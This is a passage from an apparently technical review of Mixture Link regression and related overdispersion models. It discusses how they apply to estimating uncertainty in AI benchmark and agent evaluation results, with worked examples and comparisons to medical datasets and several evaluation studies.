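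For more subpopulations, Raim and colleagues prove that a corner has at most one θⱼ strictly between 0 and 1. If two of them were, the analyst could raise one slightly and lower the other to keep the same total, or do the reverse. The point would then lie in the middle of a segment within the set, so it couldn't be a corner. This leads to a simple algorithm:

1. Pick one subpopulation to leave free.
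2. Set θ for each of the others to 0 or 1.
3. Solve for the free value, and keep the result if it is between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for every choice of free subpopulation and every pattern of zeros and ones.

There are J choices of free subpopulation and 2ᴶ⁻¹ patterns for the others, so the algorithm checks J·2ᴶ⁻¹ candidates. With π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p = 0.65, it checks 12 and keeps five: (0.7, 1, 0), (0.9, 0, 1), (0.3, 1, 1), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.75). For J = 8 it checks 1,024 candidates, whereas a general-purpose method for polyhedra that Raim considered would need 43,758 steps. The number of candidates more than doubles with each added subpopulation, but few analysts use more than a handful of subpopulations.

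### Drawing success probabilities

Every point in the set is a weighted average of the corners, so a random set of weights gives a random point. Raim and colleagues draw the weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one and treats all the corners alike. Its single parameter is Mixture Link's κ. At κ = 1, every set of weights is equally likely. With smaller values, the points tend to fall nearer the corners, where the subpopulations differ most, and with larger values they tend to fall nearer the centre. The corners can't have separate parameters because their number varies from item to item and they have no natural order.

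The distribution of a single θⱼ under this scheme has no convenient formula when there are many corners. Raim and colleagues replace it with a beta distribution, rescaled to run from the smallest to the largest value of θⱼ at any corner. They choose its two parameters, aⱼ and bⱼ, to match the mean and variance of the Dirichlet version. The replacement is exact with two corners, where both parameters equal κ, and approximate with more. Raim found in numerical comparisons that the approximate distribution of θⱼ could be noticeably wrong even when the resulting distribution of pass counts was close.

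The beta version draws each θⱼ separately, so a particular set of draws may not satisfy Σ πⱼθⱼ = p, although their means do. This doesn't affect the distribution of counts, because each item belongs to one subpopulation and its count depends only on that subpopulation's θⱼ.

Simulating the count for one item takes five steps:

1. Compute p from the item's covariates, and find the corners of the set.
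2. For each subpopulation, find the lowest and highest corner values, ℓⱼ and uⱼ, and the beta parameters aⱼ and bⱼ.
3. Draw ψⱼ from the beta distribution with those parameters, and set θⱼ = ℓⱼ + (uⱼ − ℓⱼ)ψⱼ.
4. Pick a subpopulation at random, with probabilities π₁ to π_J.
5. Draw the number of passes from a binomial distribution with K attempts and that subpopulation's θ.

With π = (0.2, 0.8), p = 0.1 and κ = 1, θ₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, and θ₂ between 0 and 0.125. One run of the simulation might draw θ₁ = 0.3 and θ₂ = 0.04, assign the item to the larger subpopulation, and simulate ten attempts, each with a 4% chance of passing.

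In Mixture Link, θ varies within each subpopulation as well as between subpopulations, unlike in a basic finite mixture, where all items in a subpopulation have the same θ.

### How much the counts vary

The variance of an item's pass count Y is

Var(Y) = Kp(1 − Kp) + K(K − 1) Σ πⱼE(θⱼ²),

where E(θⱼ²) is the average of θⱼ² over the random draws. If there are C corners, and Sⱼ and Qⱼ are the sum and the sum of squares of θⱼ over them, then E(θⱼ²) = (Qⱼ + κSⱼ²)/(C(1 + κC)).

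In the example, E(θ₁²) is (0.25 + 0.25)/6 = 0.0833 and E(θ₂²) is (0.0156 + 0.0156)/6 = 0.0052. Weighted by 0.2 and 0.8, they sum to 0.0208. With K = 10, the first term of the variance is zero because Kp = 1, and the second is 90 × 0.0208 = 1.875. The binomial variance is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0.12. A beta-binomial with the same mean and ρ makes a useful comparison:

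| Model for ten attempts, p = 0.1 | Variance | No passes | Five or more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.9 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.12 | 1.875 | 50% | 3.0% |
| Mixture Link, π = (0.2, 0.8), κ = 1 | 1.875 | 48% | 3.4% |

Both overdispersed models make five or more passes about 20 times as likely as the binomial does, and they differ little from each other. The beta-binomial's κ is 7.3 here, and Mixture Link's is 1.

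Lowering κ raises the variance or leaves it unchanged, within limits set by p and π. In the example, the variance approaches 2.81 as κ goes to zero and 1.41 as κ grows without bound. It never reaches the binomial value of 0.9, because the subpopulations have different success probabilities, 0.25 and 0.0625, even at the centre of the segment.

When J = 2, ρ also has an upper limit. At an overall pass rate of 70%, ρ cannot exceed 0.59 for any π and κ, and at 90% the limit is 0.51. The median of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems would be possible only with a pass rate between about 41% and 59%. More subpopulations raise the limit. Ten equal ones can produce any ρ between 0 and 1 at a pass rate of 70%, but the set then has 120 corners, and κ = 1 gives a ρ of only 0.008. The ρ implied by a given κ therefore depends heavily on J, so an evaluator should report that ρ alongside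 κ.

### What happens when the regression changes p

The regression affects the subpopulations only by changing p. The table shows the result for π = (0.2, 0.8) and κ = 1:

| Overall pass rate | Range and average of θ₁ | Range and average of θ₂ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 0.5, average 0.25 | 0 to 0.125, average 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0 to 1, average 0.5 | 0 to 0.25, average 0.125 | 0.27 |
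| 50% | 0 to 1, average 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.625, average 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.5 to 1, average 0.75 | 0.875 to 1, average 0.94 | 0.12 |

The smaller subpopulation is easier when the overall pass rate is 10% and harder when it is 90%. At 50%, the two subpopulations have the same average and differ only in spread. An evaluator who suspects that a fifth of the questions leaked can't treat the smaller subpopulation as the leaked questions, because leaked questions should be easier at every overall pass rate. A mixture of regressions can represent such a group. In Mixture Link, the subpopulations mainly shape the distribution of counts.

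The model also makes ρ depend on the pass rate, whereas a beta-binomial regression usually keeps ρ constant. Benchmarks may not follow the pattern in the table, which matters more when several of them share one π.

### Special and limiting cases

With one attempt per item (K = 1), the model reduces exactly to ordinary logistic regression because the constraint makes the chance of a pass, Σ πⱼE(θⱼ), equal to p. In the worked example, this chance is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.1. The factor K(K − 1) in the variance formula is also zero, which leaves only p(1 − p).

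The counts become binomial if all the mixing proportions are equal and κ grows without bound, because every θⱼ then converges to p. Equal proportions make the corners symmetrical, so each θⱼ has mean p.

**Zero inflation.** As κ approaches zero, every draw lands on a corner, where all but one of the θⱼ are 0 or 1. In the worked example, half the items would have θ = 0, 40% would have θ = 0.125 and 10% would have θ = 0.5. This is a *zero-inflated* binomial, which adds a group of items that always fail. At high pass rates, the added group always passes instead. An evaluation might have such groups if some tasks have broken graders or require a tool the model lacks.

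In the **random-clumped binomial**, an older model by Morel and Nagaraj, a "leader" attempt passes with probability p. Each attempt copies the leader's outcome with probability φ, and otherwise passes independently with probability p. Something similar could happen if an agent sometimes reused a stored plan for a task. The counts follow a mixture of two binomials, with θ = p + φ(1 − p) if the leader passes (probability p) and θ = p(1 − φ) if it fails (probability 1 − p). The model's ρ is φ².

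The random-clumped model is only loosely a special case of Mixture Link. Raim and colleagues describe it as one because its two success probabilities average to p and so belong to the constraint set. But its mixing proportions are p and 1 − p, which change with the covariates, while a Mixture Link regression holds π fixed. Even for a single p, the symmetric draw approaches the random-clumped pair only when κ is very large and φ has one particular value, which is 0.44 for p = 0.1.

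Mixture Link would be a mixture of J beta-binomial distributions, similar to the model of Ascari and Migliorati, if every θⱼ could range from 0 to 1. But the constraint on the mean narrows those ranges, to 0–0.5 and 0–0.125 in the worked example.

### Counts with no fixed maximum

Some evaluations count events instead of passes, such as the number of policy violations in a transcript. The usual first model for counts is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Raim and colleagues give a version of Mixture Link in which the regression sets the overall mean count, ϑ, usually through its logarithm so that the mean stays positive.

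The corners are much easier to find here because the subpopulation means have no upper limit. At each corner, one subpopulation has a mean of ϑ/πⱼ and all the others have a mean of zero, so there are exactly J corners. The Dirichlet and beta versions are identical, and the variance is

Var(Y) = ϑ + ϑ²[(κ + 1)/(J(1 + Jκ)) × Σ(1/πⱼ) − 1].

Suppose transcripts contain two violations on average, with π = (0.2, 0.8) and κ = 1. A fifth of the transcripts have an expected count between 0 and 10, and the rest have one between 0 and 2.5. The sum of 1/πⱼ is 6.25, the bracket is 1.083, and the variance is 2 + 4 × 1.083 = 6.3, compared with 2 for the Poisson. The share of transcripts with no violations is 31%, compared with 14% for the Poisson. The covariates could include the conversation's topic or length, and the subpopulations might be conversations with and without an unrecorded trigger for bad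 behaviour.

A single count per item can reveal overdispersion, unlike a single pass or fail, because the spread of counts across similar transcripts needn't match their mean. Standard software can also evaluate the formula for the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't need numerical integration. In the last step of the paper's simulation recipe, "Binomial" must be a mistake for "Poisson".

Other statisticians have put a regression on the overall mean without a random draw. *Statistical model for overdispersed count outcome with many zeros* (2015) describes work by Long and colleagues on a zero-inflated Poisson model whose coefficients apply to the entire population. If a share s of transcripts can never contain a violation, the rest must have a mean of ϑ/(1 − s). Because one subpopulation's mean is fixed at zero, the other's has only one possible value, so no draw is needed. Evaluators who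 expect two kinds of transcript, one of them always clean, may find this version easier to explain. It doesn't allow for extra variation among the remaining transcripts, and the 2015 paper is an attempt to add that.

### Fitting the model

The probability of an observed pass count is an average over all possible values of θ, which takes J numerical integrals for each item. A fitting procedure has to repeat these integrals every time it tries new parameter values. Raim and Neerchal fitted the model by maximum likelihood, searching numerically for the values of π, κ and the regression coefficients β that make the data most probable.

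Raim and colleagues later used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that moves through possible parameter values and, over a long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm proposes a small random change to the current β. It accepts the change if the new values are more probable given the data and the prior, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the old one. It then repeats this for π, for κ and for the ψ values from the simulation steps. Treating the ψ values as extra unknowns removes the need for the integrals.

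They ran 55,000 rounds on a dataset of 648 people, discarded the first 5,000 rounds and kept every fiftieth after that, which left 1,000 sets of parameter values. They adjusted the size of the proposed changes by hand until the algorithm accepted between 15% and 30% of them. They also sorted π in each draw to handle subpopulations swapping labels during a run.

An earlier version that still used the integrals took substantial computing time. In *Bayesian Analysis of Overdispersed Binomial Data using Mixture Link Regression* (2015), Raim, Gargano and colleagues report about six hours for Mixture Link with J = 2, nearly three hours for a mixture of two regressions and 16 minutes for binomial regression. These runs used 200,000, 100,000 and 50,000 draws respectively, so Mixture Link took only slightly longer per draw than the mixture of regressions.

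Raim and colleagues suggest a default prior for κ with a mean of 0.5 and 86% of its probability below 1. They call their priors "somewhat vague", but with two subpopulations this one favours draws near the corners and therefore more overdispersion. With few attempts per item, it could noticeably affect a prediction interval.

A larger gap is that Mixture Link has no large-sample theory. Analysts usually justify a 95% interval with a theorem that, given enough data, estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true value, with a spread that depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood. The standard proofs require a smooth likelihood, but Raim, Gargano and colleagues report that Mixture Link's likelihood appears not to be differentiable in places. The corner formulas explain why. With π = (0.2, 0.8), one of them changes form at p = 0.2. The average of θ² increases by 0.83 per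 unit of p just below that point and by 0.25 just above it, so the likelihood has a kink there.

Raim and colleagues leave open whether maximum likelihood estimates behave normally in large samples and whether a normal distribution approximates the posterior. Instead of relying on the likelihood's curvature, an analyst can simulate many datasets from the fitted model and refit it to each, as Raim did with 500 datasets. A Bayesian analysis doesn't need the normal approximation either. But neither approach guarantees that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time, and the Mixture Link papers of 2013, 2015 and 2016 include no simulations of coverage.

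### A simulated comparison

Raim, Gargano and colleagues simulated one dataset to compare Mixture Link with competing models. It has one numerical covariate, x, and 200 observations of 50 trials each, which would correspond to 200 items with 50 attempts each. The log-odds of success are 1 + x for about 10% of the observations and 0.1x for the rest, where x has little effect.

They compared three models by the Akaike information criterion, which resembles BIC but adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. Lower scores are better. Ordinary logistic regression scored 1,454, Mixture Link 1,205 and the mixture of two regressions 1,178. The mixture of regressions had an advantage because it was the model that generated the data. Mixture Link came close with one regression, and they concluded that it captured the overall mean.

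Their published coefficients support a less favourable reading. The table compares the true overall success rate with the rates that the two single-regression models imply:

| x | True rate | Logistic regression | Mixture Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 39% | 43% | 44% |
| 0 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 4 | 64% | 64% | 58% |

Mixture Link's estimates are further from the truth than logistic regression's at all three points. At x = 0, its estimated log-odds are nearly four standard errors too low, so a 95% interval would miss the true value, while the interval from logistic regression would contain it. This is probably because fitting Mixture Link attributes the unusual 10% to the spread and gives them less weight, which pulls the estimated mean towards that of the majority. Logistic regression with an intercept always reproduces the total number of successes in the data, so unusual items keep their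 full influence on the mean. This is one simulated dataset, and the authors note that a more flexible regression might have improved the fit. But it shows that a model can describe the variation far better and still estimate the overall mean worse.

An evaluator who only needs the mean can keep logistic regression and use standard errors clustered by item. Raim and Neerchal acknowledge that generalized estimating equations, a closely related method, give consistent estimates even if the analyst assumes the wrong correlation between attempts. They object that such methods may not correspond to a full probability model. Without one, the analyst can't simulate new counts or compute prediction intervals, so Mixture Link has the stronger case for those tasks.

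### Later work

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* in 2018. The publication list on Raim's website, which runs to 2026, shows no later paper on Mixture Link. *A Conway-Maxwell-Multinomial Distribution for Flexible Modeling of Clustered Categorical Data* (2019), which Raim wrote with Morris and Sellers, accounts for extra variation by modeling the association between trials directly instead of through hidden subpopulations. Its model also allows counts to vary less than they would under a binomial.

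Raim's mixlink package for R fits the binomial and Poisson versions of the model, by either maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods. RDocumentation's *Mixture Link Regression* (2017) dates the latest release to July 2017 and lists about ten downloads a month, so few people are likely to have tested the code on data like pass/fail evaluation results.

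## How much do intervals change on real data?

Raim and colleagues applied Mixture Link to two strongly overdispersed medical datasets. It fit both better than the standard models did, and its intervals for the regression coefficients were much wider than those from a binomial or Poisson model. But older corrections that add a single parameter widened the intervals about as much in one dataset and more in the other.

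### Chromosome damage in Hiroshima

The first dataset covers 648 people in Hiroshima. Researchers examined white blood cells from each person and counted those with chromosome damage, so each person corresponds to an item and each cell to an attempt. The regression models the log-odds of damage as a quadratic function of radiation dose, β₀ + β₁x + β₂x², where x is a normalized sum of neutron and gamma doses. The table gives each model's DIC (lower is better) and the posterior standard deviation (SD) of each coefficient, which is the Bayesian counterpart of a standard error.

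| Model | DIC | SD of β₀ | SD of β₁ | SD of β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 3,625 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Random-clumped binomial | 3,148 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Beta-binomial | 2,984 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Mixture Link, two subpopulations | 2,877 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

Most of the widening comes from allowing for overdispersion at all. At x = 0, the 95% interval for the damage rate is 4.4% to 4.9% under the binomial, 4.6% to 5.4% under the beta-binomial and 4.4% to 5.2% under Mixture Link. Moving from the beta-binomial to Mixture Link lowers DIC by another 108 points, but it makes the SD of the intercept (β₀) 5% smaller and those of the two dose terms 8% and 20% larger. Adding a third or fourth subpopulation changes DIC by less than 2 points. The random-clumped binomial is also a mixture of two subpopulations, but its DIC is 164 points worse than the beta-binomial's,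 so a mixture doesn't automatically fit better than a smooth curve.

The intervals nearly double even though people differ only slightly, because each person contributed many cells. At a damage rate of 5%, the fitted Mixture Link implies a ρ of about 0.02, but with around a hundred cells per person (judging by how much the intervals widened), the design effect is more than 3. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74 on programming problems, which would give five attempts per item a design effect of 4. An evaluator who pooled such attempts would make an error about as large as the binomial model's here.

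The choice of model also changes the estimates. The 95% intervals for β₁, 0.73 to 0.90 under the beta-binomial and 0.92 to 1.09 under Mixture Link, don't overlap, although both coefficients describe the same overall mean. At x = 2, the estimated damage rate is 13.3% under the beta-binomial and 15.3% under Mixture Link. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which model to use, which for β₁ is at least as large as the uncertainty within each model.

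The likely reason is that the dose curve has the wrong shape. Raim and colleagues checked each model with quantile residuals, which convert an observation's position in its predicted distribution into a score. If the model is right, the scores look like random draws from a standard normal distribution. The beta-binomial and Mixture Link scores came much closer to this than the binomial scores. But under every model the scores formed a systematic pattern when plotted against the predicted damage rate, and they conclude that the regression doesn't fully explain the mean. When no quadratic fits, the models produce different curves because they weight the observations differently. The misfit may also cause some of the apparent overdispersion, because people whose true rates lie above or below the fitted curve look like members of a hidden subpopulation. An evaluation would have the same problem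 if, for example, the pass rate fell suddenly beyond a certain task length and the regression assumed a gradual decline.

In a plot by Raim and colleagues, Mixture Link gives the widest prediction intervals for individual people, followed by the beta-binomial. They do not count how many people fell inside each model's intervals.

### Hospital stays in Arizona

The second dataset records how many days each of 376 heart patients spent in one Arizona hospital. The regression predicts length of stay from procedure type, sex, whether the admission was an emergency, and whether the patient was at least 75. The usual model for overdispersed counts is the negative binomial, which lets the Poisson mean vary between patients according to a smooth distribution, as the beta-binomial does for success probabilities.

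| Model | DIC | SD of intercept | Stay after bypass surgery relative to angioplasty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2,393 | 0.054 | 2.33 times (2.16–2.50) |
| Negative binomial | 2,125 | 0.086 | 2.34 times (2.08–2.62) |
| Mixture Link, eight subpopulations | 2,059 | 0.076 | 2.57 times (2.33–2.85) |

Mixture Link fits best, but the negative binomial gives the widest intervals, so choosing the best-fitting model does not guarantee the most cautious intervals. Across the five coefficients, Mixture Link's standard deviations are 34% to 42% larger than the Poisson model's and 12% to 16% smaller than the negative binomial's.

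Mixture Link's intervals are narrower even though it allows for more variation. For patients with a mean stay of five days, the published parameters imply a variance of about 10 under the negative binomial and 14 under Mixture Link. The width of an interval for the mean depends on the assumed shape of the distribution as well as its variance. If most stays are similar in length and a few are very long, a model with that shape can estimate the mean mainly from the typical stays. The extra precision is real only if the assumed shape is right, and a wrong shape can pull the estimate away from the ordinary average, as it did in the previous section's simulated comparison. Here Mixture Link's estimate for bypass surgery, 2.57, lies outside the Poisson interval, while the negative binomial's is almost the same as the Poisson estimate.

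The eight subpopulations probably don't correspond to eight kinds of patient. DIC fell from 2,095 with two subpopulations to 2,061 with five and then barely changed, and fitting nine ran into computational problems. A mixture with this many parts is mostly a flexible way to draw a curve. The regression again seems to need refinement, because its residuals vary more for patients with short predicted stays.

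Raim and colleagues' plot for this dataset isn't good evidence that Mixture Link predicts better than the negative binomial. They left out the negative binomial's prediction intervals because the upper limits were far above the plot's range. But with the spread parameter they report, a patient with an expected stay of 10 days would have an upper limit of only about 23 days. They may have entered the parameter incorrectly when computing the predictions.

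### Beta-binomial models of benchmarks

No study of language models has yet reported fitting a Mixture Link model. Of the studies discussed here, only one, on models used as graders, fits a finite mixture of any kind. The others test whether a beta-binomial or a hierarchical regression improves on simpler methods.

Two of them start from the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In it, the log-odds that language model i passes item j equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. The binomial version assumes attempts are independent once ability and difficulty are known. The beta-binomial version adds one parameter, κ, which lets the success probability for each model-item pair vary around the predicted value.

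Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted both versions to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial fitted markedly better on both. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but they conclude that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty, which matters when two agents have similar scores. They don't report in the abstract how many points wider the intervals became.

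Another test of this kind comes from the security company AISLE. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether smaller, cheaper models can rediscover 95 software vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI system had found. The researchers ran each of ten models on each vulnerability four times with an automatically written briefing on the code and four times without it, for a total of 7,600 runs. Each of the 1,900 combinations of model, vulnerability and briefing condition therefore has between 0 and 4 successes.

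| Model of the counts | ELPD (higher is better) | Shortfall from the best | Standard error of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch, beta-binomial | −1,769 | – | – |
| Rasch with item discrimination, beta-binomial | −1,775 | 6 | 6 |
| Rasch with item discrimination, binomial | −1,880 | 110 | 21 |
| Rasch, binomial | −1,924 | 155 | 21 |

The beta-binomial's advantage of 155 is about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Spread over 1,900 counts, it means that the beta-binomial gives a typical count about 8% more probability than the binomial does. (Simecek and colleagues write that a smaller κ means that attempts agree less than coin flips would. It is the other way round: they agree more.)

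The effect on the error bars is less clear, because Simecek and colleagues plot intervals for the models' abilities only under the preferred beta-binomial. Their main results count each vulnerability once, as found or not found in four runs, so correlation among those runs can't make the intervals too narrow. The best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities (68%), with an interval from 58.5% to 76.9%.

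### HiBayES and the GAIA benchmark

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package for this kind of analysis, built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The package uses hierarchical regressions, in which related groups of results share information. In one example, the researchers ran four models on the 165 tasks of the agent benchmark GAIA, with about ten repeats per task. They tested two of the models at several levels of reasoning effort and collected 11,650 results in total. On most tasks, the models either always passed or always failed.

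They compared a beta-binomial regression with a binomial one and found that the beta-binomial had the better WAIC. They say the binomial model doesn't estimate a separate success probability for each task, but its equation contains the same task effect as the beta-binomial's. The beta-binomial adds a separate success probability for each combination of task, model and effort level, so its better fit shows that the task effect leaves some variation unexplained. The prior may contribute to this, because it gives a 95% probability that the SD of the task effects is below about 1 on the log-odds scale, which is small for tasks that models nearly always pass or nearly always fail. With this many results the data can largely override such a prior, but a comparison with a looser one would show whether it contributes.

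Luettgau and colleagues recommend beta-binomial models for evaluations of agents. The GAIA results support using these models to describe the counts, but the researchers don't report how much wider the models made the intervals.

Their other two examples do compare intervals, on question-answering benchmarks, and they describe the conventional ones as too narrow. But they set 95% intervals beside error bars of one standard error, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide as that by definition. The difference disappears when both are 95% intervals:

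| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions | HiBayES, 95% | Binomial formula, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,257 | 44% to 49% | 44% to 50% |
| Reasoning | 6,768 | 83% to 85% | 83% to 85% |

This is expected, because hidden differences among questions can't widen the interval when each question has only one response. The overall score does change, because HiBayES defines the average differently. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, since most of them test reasoning, while HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two subjects. An evaluator could also get that midpoint by averaging the two subject scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page likewise says that, when comparing two models, the method finds differences similar to those from conventional tests.

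A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026), compares simple confidence intervals, bootstraps of individual items and of whole clusters, and the hierarchical regressions in HiBayES. On an agent benchmark, the regressions' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

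Stability is useful when each run costs a lot of money, but it doesn't show that the intervals have good coverage. Hierarchical regressions pull the estimates for small groups towards a common value, which makes them steadier whether or not that value is right. A method that always estimated 50% would be perfectly stable. Testing coverage would require simulating small evaluations with known true values, or drawing small samples from a very large evaluation, and checking how often the intervals contain the true value or the full result.

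### Language models as graders

Human labels allow a more direct check. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests how well language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions are correct. Seven models judged 150 answers from a balanced set and 100 from a harder one, ten times each, with three prompts, which gives 42 settings, 21 on each set.

The analysis treats correct and incorrect answers as two hidden subpopulations. In the simpler version, the number of "correct" verdicts on an answer follows a mixture of two binomials, so the judge accepts every incorrect answer with one probability and every correct answer with another. The second version replaces each binomial with a beta-binomial, so the acceptance probability can vary within each group. Neither version uses the human labels, which serve only to check the results. The table shows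 how often the 95% interval contained the judge's actual false acceptance rate, the share of its verdicts on incorrect answers that were "correct".

| Model of the verdicts | Answers | Intervals containing the true rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two binomials | Balanced set | 0 of 21 | 4 points |
| Two binomials | Harder set | 0 of 21 | 6 points |
| Two beta-binomials | Balanced set | 19 of 21 | 53 points |
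| Two beta-binomials | Harder set | 12 of 21 | 38 points |

The mixture of binomials fails because judges tend to give the same verdict each time they grade the same answer. The model cannot represent a wrong answer that is unusually convincing, so if a judge accepts one all ten times, the model puts it in the correct group, which makes the estimated error rate too low. It underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42 settings, typically by 0.31.

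A finite mixture can therefore give very misleading intervals if it allows no variation within its subpopulations. Mixture Link does allow such variation, so it is closer in structure to the second version, but these results don't show how it would perform. The second version's intervals are also too wide to be very informative. On the balanced set, the average interval covers more than half of the range from 0% to 100%.

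The poor result on the harder set has a different cause. Identifying which hidden group is which requires an assumption, and the model assumes that judges accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In seven of the harder set's settings, the judge had no reference answer and did the opposite, and all seven intervals missed. The other two misses on the harder set, and both misses on the balanced set, involved the smallest judge, which could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A better description of the spread wouldn't solve this problem, because the verdicts don't show which group is the correct one.

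A few human labels do solve this problem. In a simulation with 500 items and 50 labels, the same paper tests *prediction-powered inference*, which takes the share of items the judge accepts and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labelled items. This method doesn't model the correlation between verdicts. Its intervals for the share of correct items had 94% to 95% coverage in all three scenarios, while the beta-binomial mixture without labels had 67%, 33% and 32%. Adding the labels to the mixture gave the same coverage with narrower intervals, but the mixture had an advantage because the simulated data came from it.

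### What overdispersion means once item difficulty is in the model

In a basic beta-binomial, the spread parameter mostly measures how much items differ in difficulty. In a Rasch model, each item already has its own difficulty, so κ measures the remaining variation. Suppose a language model's ability and an item's difficulty imply a 50% chance of passing, and the language model passes all ten attempts. It might be especially good at that item, perhaps because a similar problem was in its training data. Or the ten attempts might have shared a temporary condition, such as the state of the server or the test environment. In the first case, another ten attempts next week would probably all pass, while in the second they might all fail.

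One batch of attempts per model and item can't show whether success probabilities vary because of lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular items or because of conditions that all attempts in a batch share. Let a and b be the variances due to these two sources, respectively. Two attempts in the same batch have a covariance of a + b, so the data determine only the sum. The beta-binomial likelihood is the same however that sum is divided between a and b.

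The standard error of benchmark accuracy depends on how much of the leftover variance comes from lasting strengths and how much from batch conditions. For example, a benchmark might have 100 items with ten attempts each, a predicted pass rate of 50% on every item, and a leftover variance of 0.04 (κ = 5.25). If all of that variance comes from lasting strengths, it would be the same each time the benchmark is repeated, and the standard error is 1.4 points. If it all comes from batch conditions that vary independently across items, those conditions would change with each repeat, and the standard error is 2.5 points. The standard error of generalized accuracy is 2.5 points in both cases, and it can be estimated from item averages without separating the two sources.

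HoF-Bench gives some evidence that models have lasting strengths. One run from each of the four best models would find 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four runs of the single best model, because the models miss different things. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities and 31% of those in C. The difficulty parameters account for C being harder overall, but not for a language model being unusually good at C. The Rasch model in that study has no term for such strengths, so κ has to account for them.

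The ELPD values support the same conclusion. Item discrimination lets some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. Adding it to the binomial model raised ELPD by 45 points, 29% of the beta-binomial's gain, but adding it to the beta-binomial did not raise ELPD. So part of what looked like correlation between runs was a predictable pattern across models and items. Simecek and colleagues considered four runs per combination too few to estimate several abilities, and cite an earlier AISLE study that used three ability factors for 50 models and 50 vulnerabilities.

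To separate the two sources, an evaluator needs at least two independent batches for each model and item. Attempts in different batches share the lasting strengths but not the batch conditions, so their covariance equals a. Subtracting a from the covariance within batches gives b. Two batches of five attempts on different days require no more attempts than one batch of ten. The batches should also differ in whatever might cause the dependence, such as the server session or the copy of the test environment. Bay and Yearick followed this design in their five sessions with a small Llama model, described in the first section, and found almost no dependence between attempts. If that is typical, most of the leftover variation in other studies comes from lasting strengths, but agents that work in changeable environments may be different.

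For such agents, the evaluator can also vary the environment deliberately. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes running agents that operate computer programs on several scenarios, with several configurations of each scenario and several attempts at each configuration. Its bootstrap resamples all three levels. The paper warns that resampling only the attempts makes intervals far too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from scenarios and configurations. The design can also show how much of the variation comes from the configuration, which an analysis of total passes per scenario would hide.

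*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* suggests collecting different numbers of verdicts on the same items as another check. This would test whether every pair of verdicts is equally correlated, as the beta-binomial assumes. Separating lasting strengths from batch conditions would also require verdicts from separate batches.

### Small benchmarks

Error bars can be too narrow even without overdispersion. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examine error bars based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. They find that these error bars work for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but are usually much too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred.

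The problem is easiest to see when a model does very well. Suppose a model attempts 30 questions once each and has a 95% chance of passing each one. It passes all 30 questions 21% of the time, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Mostly for this reason, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time. Every question has the same chance of a pass here, so there is no hidden variation to correct for.

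Better formulas exist for this case. The Wilson interval, which Simecek and colleagues use, computes the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed share. After 30 passes out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian alternatives that are easy to compute.

Repeated attempts can make a benchmark look larger than it is. Ten attempts on each of the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level give 260 results, but the correct formula for generalized accuracy still uses only 26 item averages, so the normal approximation is doubtful. A bootstrap of whole items doesn't help if the model passes every attempt, because every resample is then identical. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an artificial cluster of results to the data before resampling. Some resamples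 then include that cluster, which can keep the interval from shrinking to a point.

A hierarchical model can help with small groups by using information from larger ones, but it often narrows the intervals. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. The bootstrap interval for the difference between two models' average accuracy runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, so it includes zero even though the models do differ. A beta-binomial hierarchical model with prior information about the tasks reduces the influence of the small task's noise. The improvement depends on that prior information being right, and an evaluator with few questions has little data to check it.

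## How many attempts per item does it take to detect subpopulations?

Two attempts per item are enough to show that items differ in difficulty. Estimating two subpopulations takes at least three attempts per item, and estimating three takes at least five, however many items the benchmark has.

### What K attempts reveal

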